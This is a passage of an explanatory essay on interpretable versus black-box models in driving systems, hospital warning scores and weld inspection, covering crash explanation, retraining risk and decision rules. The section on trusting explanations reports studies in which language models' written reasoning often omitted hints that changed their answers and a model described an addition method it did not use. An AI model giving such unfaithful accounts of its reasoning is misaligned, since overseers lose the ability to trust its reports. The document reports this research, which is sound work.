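Researchers at King's College London treat the network as a black box and experiment on its surroundings. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) start from a simulated crash on an obstacle track and search for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces it. The simplest version of their method reruns the simulation for every possible combination of removed obstacles.

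The method needs two restrictions to avoid wrong answers. First, when an obstacle is removed, the car must still hit the same obstacle as before, because otherwise the remaining obstacles explain a different accident. Second, the explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensors had detected before the crash, since one further along the track can't have influenced it. The method therefore needs a record of what the car observed as well as where it went.

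Each extra obstacle doubles the number of combinations, so the researchers also built a shortcut. It removes obstacles at random and records which removals prevent the crash. An obstacle whose removal alone prevents the crash gets a "responsibility" of 1, and one that must be removed together with another gets ½. The program then adds obstacles to an empty track, starting with the most responsible, until the same crash happens again. It can then search this set for a smaller one.

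Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on 32 crashes of a car controlled by a neural network. The table shows the median number of simulation runs and, in brackets, the median number of obstacles in the explanation.

| Obstacles on the track | All combinations | Shortcut with last step, 200 random trials | Shortcut without last step, 100 random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 237 (2) | 105 (5) |
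| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 342 (2.5) | 105 (5.5) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 335 (3) | 109 (9) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 399 (3) | 109 (9.5) |

The shortcut wastes time on a simple scene. With 15 obstacles, it needs about a third as many runs and finds equally small explanations, but only if it completes the last step. Without that step, the typical explanation lists nine or ten obstacles when three would do, and an engineer couldn't tell from the list which ones mattered.

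Removing an obstacle is a crude experiment, and several removals may work equally well. In one crash, taking away any of five obstacles prevented the accident, so all five scored 1, though only three belonged to the explanation. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore move obstacles as well, and score each one by

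responsibility = 1 / (1 + *d*)

where *d* is the size of the smallest change found that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. The three obstacles in the explanation now scored 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two 0.38 and 0.36. Working back from the formula, a shift of 0.11 was enough for the first, compared with about 1.8 for the last. On 15 kinds of track in two simulators, with 100 crashes each, the new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one.

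Khen Elimelech correctly says in King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* that failure statistics "cannot definitively tell you why a self-driving car made the specific error". His own method identifies the obstacles that are enough to make the controller crash the car in a particular way. An engineer can use that to generate similar crashes and look for a pattern, such as a gap slightly narrower than the car, but the method doesn't explain why the network steers into the gap.

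The method also assumes that only the surroundings vary from run to run. A real crash also depends on grip, sensor noise and other people, and a simulator has to reproduce it before anyone can remove things. One crash may have several smallest sets, each sufficient alone, so an investigator who stops at the first may fix only part of the problem.

### How far to trust an explanation

Anybody with the simulator can check the King's College result by running the three obstacles again, which is a great advantage over most post-hoc explanations. A fluent verbal explanation can't be checked this way. Tomov similarly complains that when systems explain a car's driving in ordinary language, the explanations are easy to understand but may be inaccurate.

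Experiments on language models in 2025 support him. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The models write this reasoning before they answer, so it isn't strictly post-hoc, and one would expect it to be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards.

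Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a clearer case the same year in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the correct answer, 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was sensible but did not match what the network had done.

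The percentages come from language models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't carry over to driving systems. But in driving systems too, neither a correct output nor a plausible reason confirms the other. If a car had announced "stopping for cyclist" on the test track, everyone present would have believed it, whether or not that was why the car stopped.

A team can still use such an explanation by treating it as a prediction and testing it. If the car stopped because of the cone, it should not stop when the cone is gone. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, so the explanation was wrong. This test is the fifth step of the procedure, and it works on any system that the team can rerun. If nobody can reproduce a crash, a post-hoc explanation of it remains a guess.

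### Changing a rule and retraining a network

After the cause comes the repair, and the radar brake's filter shows how far a team can foresee the effect of one. The filter restarted too late, so the team wants fewer rejections before a restart. But it also rejects one good reading in 20, and a few of these in a row will trigger a restart for no reason, which throws away the smoothed estimate. If such rejections are independent and the radar takes ten readings a second, the choices are:

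| Rejections before a restart | Braking starts at | Impact speed | Needless restart, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 m | 8 m/s | Every 4 days of driving |
| 4 | 27 m | 5.7 m/s | Every 4.7 hours |
| 3 | 29 m | No impact | Every 14 minutes |
| 2 | 29 m | No impact | Every 42 seconds |

A threshold of three rejected readings in a row is the obvious choice for this crash, though it leaves no margin. On any drive where the filter never rejects three in a row, the old and new programs give identical commands. The team can therefore search its recordings for drives where it does and retest only those.

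Retraining a network to fix one failure can change its behavior in other situations, because retraining may change any of the weights, and each weight can affect many situations. Suppose a network misses 40 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians, and after retraining on more images it misses 30. It may have learned to detect ten more people and changed nothing else, or it may now detect 25 that it used to miss and miss 15 that it used to detect. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so the team should list the new misses separately and look at each one. Even then, the team will find only the new misses that occur in its recordings.

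The team can limit the damage by leaving the network unchanged and adding a rule around it. For example, a rule that caps the speed near a detected cyclist changes nothing on roads without cyclists. But the rule doesn't fix the cause of the failure, and if the planner needs a new rule after every incident, the combined effect of its rules will eventually be as hard to predict as in TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on airliners.

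Repairs to classical software can also be large. The update after Ingenuity's sixth flight covered much of its navigation software, and the elevation maps corrected one assumption but introduced another, that the maps are accurate. The helicopter's team tested its updates in stages. When it updated the separate flight-control software in June 2021 to fix a timer fault that had interfered with take-offs, it first spun the rotors at only 50 revolutions a minute, then flew the helicopter three days later. A retrained network can be tested in the same stages, but the team has to choose the tests without knowing which behaviour the retraining has changed.

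## Weighing accuracy against failures that can be diagnosed

If engineers know the conditions under which a model fails, they can switch to a fallback in those conditions and prevent some of its mistakes from doing harm. A less accurate model can therefore be safer, but only if enough of its mistakes happen under conditions the engineers know about.

### A decision rule

Let m_A be the number of dangerous events that a simple model misses in a test, and let a be the share of those misses that a monitor and fallback would catch. For a black-box model, call the same quantities m_B and b. The team then compares the misses that remain:

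m_A × (1 − a) against m_B × (1 − b)

Suppose a car maker tests a simple obstacle detector and a neural network on the same 100,000 obstacles. The simple detector misses 2,000, including 500 in heavy rain and 340 with snow on the sensor. The car can recognise both conditions and slow down. The network misses 1,600, and the only pattern the testers have found is that 320 of them happen in the dark.

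| | Misses | Caught by the fallback | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detector | 2,000 | 840 (42%) | 1,160 |
| Neural network | 1,600 | 320 (20%) | 1,280 |

The simple detector makes 25% more mistakes but leaves 120 fewer of them uncaught. It wins as long as

a > 1 − m_B × (1 − b) / m_A = 1 − 1,280/2,000 = 0.36

The network can also become the better choice without retraining. If the testers find another condition that explains 160 of its misses, b rises to 30% and only 1,120 misses remain.

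The shares are fractions of the misses, not of the entries in an FMEA. A team may have documented 20 failure modes that together account for only 5% of the misses. The team should also measure a and b on fresh data, because a condition found by studying one set of misses will usually explain the next set less well.

The calculation assumes that the fallback always works. If it prevents harm in only a fraction f of the cases it catches, the two models are equal when

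2,000 − 840f = 1,600 − 320f

which gives f ≈ 0.77. The simple detector depends more on its fallback, so it loses if slowing down helps less than 77% of the time.

Chance also makes the size of the advantage uncertain. If the two models' remaining misses don't overlap, the standard error of the difference is about √(1,160 + 1,280) ≈ 49, so the true advantage could be from about 20 to 220 misses. With 10,000 obstacles and the same proportions, the test wouldn't show which model misses fewer.

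Teams sometimes argue that a readable model will improve faster after release because they can trace its failures. Suppose a starts at 30%, which leaves the simple detector with 1,400 uncaught misses, 120 more than the network. If the team later diagnoses a condition behind 160 of them, the total falls to 1,240, below the network's 1,280. Until then, users face the extra 120 misses, so future diagnosis seems a weak reason to release the worse model today, unless a small trial can provide the diagnoses first.

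### False alarms and needless fallbacks

A car that slows down in heavy rain does so every time, although the detector would have seen most obstacles anyway. Suppose that during the same driving, the simple detector and its monitor intervene needlessly 30,000 times and the network and its monitor 12,000 times. If one needless intervention costs 1 unit, then

total cost = remaining misses × cost of a miss + needless interventions

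| Cost of a miss | Simple detector | Neural network | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,190,000 | 1,292,000 | Simple detector |
| 150 | 204,000 | 204,000 | Equal |
| 100 | 146,000 | 140,000 | Neural network |

A collision with a pedestrian is far worse than 150 brief slowdowns, so the simple detector still looks better here. That changes if the slowdowns are themselves dangerous. If one needless slowdown in 150 causes an accident as bad as a miss, the simple detector's 18,000 extra slowdowns cause 120 accidents, which cancels its advantage. Drivers may also switch off a system that slows the car too often, and lose its protection altogether.

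### Hospital warning scores

Hospitals are a real test of the rule because they use both simple and complex scores to spot patients who are getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which Britain's Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012, gives points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness. A nurse can work out the total, which runs from 0 to 20, by hand. According to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, an updated version, NEWS2, is now mandatory in England's acute hospitals and ambulance services.

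*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared three simple scores with three proprietary AI scores on 362,926 hospital stays. The patients were adults on the ordinary wards of seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between March 2019 and November 2023. In 16,693 stays (4.6%), the patient died on the ward or moved from there to intensive care. The AUC (often called AUROC in medical papers) measures how well each score predicted either event within 24 hours. The last two columns count hospital stays at each score's high-risk threshold, calculated by subtraction from the study's figures.

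| Score | AUC | Deteriorations missed | Needless alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (AI, many trees) | 0.895 | 3,982 | 33,971 |
| NEWS2 (simple) | 0.831 | 5,769 | 39,588 |
| NEWS (simple) | 0.829 | 5,455 | 40,253 |
| Rothman Index (AI) | 0.828 | 8,766 | 21,109 |
| Epic Deterioration Index (AI) | 0.808 | 7,726 | 29,029 |
| MEWS (simple) | 0.757 | 5,865 | 49,719 |

NEWS beat the Epic index, which hundreds of hospitals use. At the high-risk threshold, NEWS missed fewer patients but gave more needless alerts, so a hospital short of staff might have hesitated to choose it. At the lower, moderate-risk threshold, there was no such trade-off, since NEWS caught 370 more deteriorations with 6,170 fewer alerts.

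NEWS lost to eCART. For NEWS to leave fewer missed patients at the high-risk threshold, its users would have to catch more than

1 − 3,982/5,455 ≈ 27%

of its misses in some other way, assuming they caught none of eCART's. If they caught 20% of eCART's misses, they would need 42%. Nobody has measured these shares, but some of the conditions are known. NEWS uses only current readings, so a patient whose blood pressure fell overnight and then recovered can get a normal score. Two of eCART's most important inputs are the lowest blood pressure and the fastest breathing rate of the past 24 hours.

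At the moderate-risk threshold, eCART becomes the better choice because NEWS raises so many needless alerts. NEWS caught 66 more deteriorations than eCART, but it also flagged 41,540 more patients. Few hospitals would accept roughly 630 extra alerts for each extra patient caught.

The comparison is weaker evidence about interpretability than it seems, because NEWS is not the best interpretable model that could be built from hospital records. Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead partly to its dozens of extra inputs, and an additive model could use many of these too. The Epic index is proprietary, and its developers haven't published a peer-reviewed validation, so its poor result is as much a warning about secrecy as about complexity.

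There are also reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study and may have prevented some of the deteriorations those scores predicted, but the researchers calculated the other scores afterwards. At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART. In two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS.

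Later work mostly supports the more complex models. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) report an AUC of 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS, but several of the same researchers took part, so this is not independent confirmation. An older review of six studies by Linnen and colleagues, summarised in *MultiCardioNet*, found a similar gap, with an average AUC of 0.80 for statistical and machine-learning models and 0.73 for simple scores. Staff had to examine 4.9 patients for each true case with the models, compared with 7.1 with the simple scores.

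It is much less clear that better prediction saves patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a review that found only one individually randomised trial of a warning score, which showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that, among 2,906 patients with an AI alert, 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But staff chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomises the introduction of such a system across clusters of patients,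 which should give better evidence.

### The case for the black box

The philosopher Alex London argues that doctors have never insisted on understanding how a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors accepted these drugs because trials showed that they worked. Patients sometimes suffered when doctors trusted an explanation over trials. For example, surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because their theory predicted fewer recurrences, until trials proved the theory wrong.

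London also points out that lower accuracy harms people, just as unexplained errors do. According to the Yale figures, a hospital that chose NEWS over eCART because it is easier to understand would miss another 1,473 deteriorating patients at the high-risk threshold.

London also reads the pneumonia study differently. He considers the model's prediction of low risk for asthmatic patients correct under usual care, and objects only to using it, untested, to decide whom to admit. He recommends restricting each model to tasks for which it has been validated and testing it against standard care in trials. He adds that an interpretable model may even encourage misuse, because people mistake the associations they see in it for causes.

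This remedy works only if someone notices that the tested task differs from the real one. In the pneumonia project, the team noticed because it could read a rule about asthma. Trials could also have revealed the problem, but possibly only after hospitals had sent asthmatic patients home.

The comparison with drugs also has limits, because a model's inputs change with a hospital's equipment and staff, while an aspirin tablet is much the same everywhere. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine. If a hospital had bought different machines, the network could have become less accurate without the hospital knowing why. The network's own developers found the problem, though they had to look for it, so Rudin's claim that an interpretable model would certainly have exposed it is too strong.

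Other philosophers reply that accuracy alone doesn't help patients, since doctors have to act on the output and may ignore a tool they don't understand. Experts do tend to abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, especially opaque ones. But Edelson and colleagues cite a randomised study in which clinicians were likely to follow an AI even when it was biased, so a hospital can't count on distrust to keep doctors from acting on a black box's errors.

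Post-hoc explanations are a possible compromise. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and their co-authors object that the opaque function still makes the decision, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* counters that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

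London's argument is convincing where outcomes are frequent enough to measure. Thousands of ward patients deteriorate in a single hospital system, so researchers can find out which of two scores misses fewer of them without understanding how either score works. The argument doesn't apply to an emergency brake whose dangerous failures are too rare for any trial to measure.

### Do people notice a transparent model's mistakes?

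Operators might catch some of a readable model's mistakes themselves, which would raise *a* without any monitor. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The models made practically the same predictions, but they differed in the number of inputs and in whether participants could see how the inputs produced the price or only the result.

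Participants who could see inside a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its advice more closely, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd features. Rudin and colleagues, who favour interpretable models, acknowledge that human experiments in this field have produced some "nonintuitive results".

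Andrew Bell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), which compared models in two public-policy settings. They asked people to anticipate a model's output, identify its most important input, and say how well they felt they understood it. People understood the black-box models as well as they understood the interpretable ones. More information about a model sometimes seemed to confuse them.

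These experiments tested people who use a model's output, not engineers with logs, test equipment and several weeks to find a fault. The share a in the decision rule mostly depends on what such engineers can find. Rudin and colleagues mention a survey in which organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting. Putting a readable formula on the driver's display doesn't make the radar brake safer, so a team should count a miss as caught only if a monitor catches it or a test with real operators shows that they do.

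### Pricing the errors of a weld inspector

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, offer a more formal way to decide. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British principle that requires people to reduce a risk until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit. They define the risk of using a model as its expected cost:

risk = sum of (probability of a situation × probability of an output in that situation × cost of the result)

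This does the same job as the decision rule but puts a price on each kind of error.

Their example is inspecting X-ray images of welds for cracks, porosity (gas bubbles) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't reach through the joint. An inspector costs £350 per image and, they assume for simplicity, never makes a mistake. A neural network costs nothing per image but is sometimes wrong. In a hybrid scheme, the inspector rechecks every image in which the network reports a crack or a lack of penetration.

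In a test on 246 images, the network labelled nine of the 169 defective welds as sound. Under the paper's assumptions, failing to repair a lack of penetration costs £97,500 on average, failing to repair a crack costs half as much, and failing to repair porosity costs a tenth as much. The table shows the expected cost per image, including repairs.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network | Hybrid |
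|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The choice depends on how many welds are sound. The hybrid saves £306 on each sound weld and costs an average of £1,666 more on each defective one, if the three defects are equally common. It is therefore cheaper than the inspector when the share of sound welds exceeds

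1,666 / (1,666 + 306) ≈ 84.5%

The hybrid's containment is aimed at the wrong errors. The inspector cancels needless repairs but never sees a defective weld that the network classifies as sound. If 900 of 1,000 welds are sound, the hybrid costs about £391,000 and leaves about seven defective welds unrepaired, while a perfect inspector working alone costs £500,000 and leaves none. To catch those seven, the team would have to know which images the network tends to misclassify, such as overexposed ones, and send those to the inspector as well.

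The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the inspector is perfect. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic and chose it as the hardest standard for the network to meet. On their figures, if the inspector missed just 3% of defects, the network alone would cost about the same on defective welds, and it is already cheaper on sound ones. A team that compares a network with an idealised human or formula may reject the safer option.

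The network recognised all 60 cases of lack of penetration, but the calculation still gives it a 1 in 64 chance of classifying such a weld as sound. This is because the calculation starts by treating all four answers as equally likely. This chance of error adds about £1,500 to the expected cost, more than the difference between the network and the inspector. The caution is reasonable, since 60 successes can't rule out an error rate of 5%.

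A team can use the same calculation to decide how much more testing to buy. For 100 images of welds with a lack of penetration, Di Francesco and colleagues put the value of further testing at up to £5,107, because the results could change which method is best. For sound welds the value is practically zero, since no plausible result would change the choice. They suggest that a team has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) when more testing would cost more than it is worth. British regulators usually expect people to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a team should treat the break-even point as a minimum.

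The method doesn't include the cost of diagnosing faults, but a team could add it. If engineers would need one leak to find a fault in a readable method and three to find one in the network, the network's expected cost should include the two extra leaks.

### Should the law require interpretable models?

Rudin has proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her example is a list of three rules that predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors. Under Rudin's proposal, a company could be held accountable for selling the complicated tool when the simple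 one performs as well.

Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who says legislators could require interpretable models at least where performance is equivalent. Kayser-Bril sees the obstacle as commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

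It is difficult to decide when two tools perform equally well. The Epic index did worse than NEWS at Yale but apparently better in Michigan, so the same product could be illegal in one hospital and legal in another. Which tool does better may also depend on the measure, as when NEWS caught slightly more patients than eCART but produced far more alerts.

The burden of proof is another problem. Rudin and colleagues describe a version of the mandate in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Nobody can try every possible model, so they expect such a law would rarely, if ever, allow a black box in a high-stakes decision. Requiring a documented search by competent people would be fairer, but it would still take time and expertise, and Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts who can build interpretable models. She also warns that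 too broad a mandate could drive companies away from work that would benefit society.

Rudin's weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A company could satisfy this with a deliberately poor attempt, although Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage that. Letting independent researchers use the same test data would be a better safeguard. The weaker proposal seems the more sensible law to start with, because buyers often lack the evidence they need to apply a stricter one. For example, Edelson and colleagues believe that nobody had published full accuracy figures at every threshold for the Epic or Rothman scores before their study.

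Neither proposal settles the harder cases, where the black box is somewhat more accurate. SE-ML's *Employ Interpretable Models When Possible*, a voluntary guideline for software engineers, recommends accepting a small loss of performance for an interpretable model, but says that black boxes have significant advantages in recognising objects. The guideline doesn't define "small", so a team still has to compare each model's remaining misses.

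### Which choice the evidence favours

| Situation | Choice it favours | Evidence that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Both models miss about equally many dangerous cases | Interpretable model | A larger test in which the black box misses clearly fewer of them |
| The simple model misses more, but many of its misses occur in conditions the system can detect | Simple model with a monitor and fallback | Fresh data in which the monitor catches less than the break-even share, or a fallback that often fails |
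| The fallback is costly or dangerous | Model with fewer needless interventions | A safer fallback, or a higher cost for each miss |
| Failures are frequent enough to measure, and a person makes the decision | More accurate model, even if it is a black box | A trial that shows no benefit to patients or users, or a loss of accuracy after conditions change |
| A vendor's secret model has no published comparison with a simple score | Published simple score | A local test in which the vendor's model misses fewer cases with no more alerts |
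| The software must recognise people or objects in images | Neural network, with classical checks on what follows | A readable method that misses no more of them on the same images |
| Failures are too rare to measure, and physics connects the inputs to the right output | Classical algorithm | Frequent situations in which its assumptions fail, or a proof that a more accurate network meets the same safety requirement |
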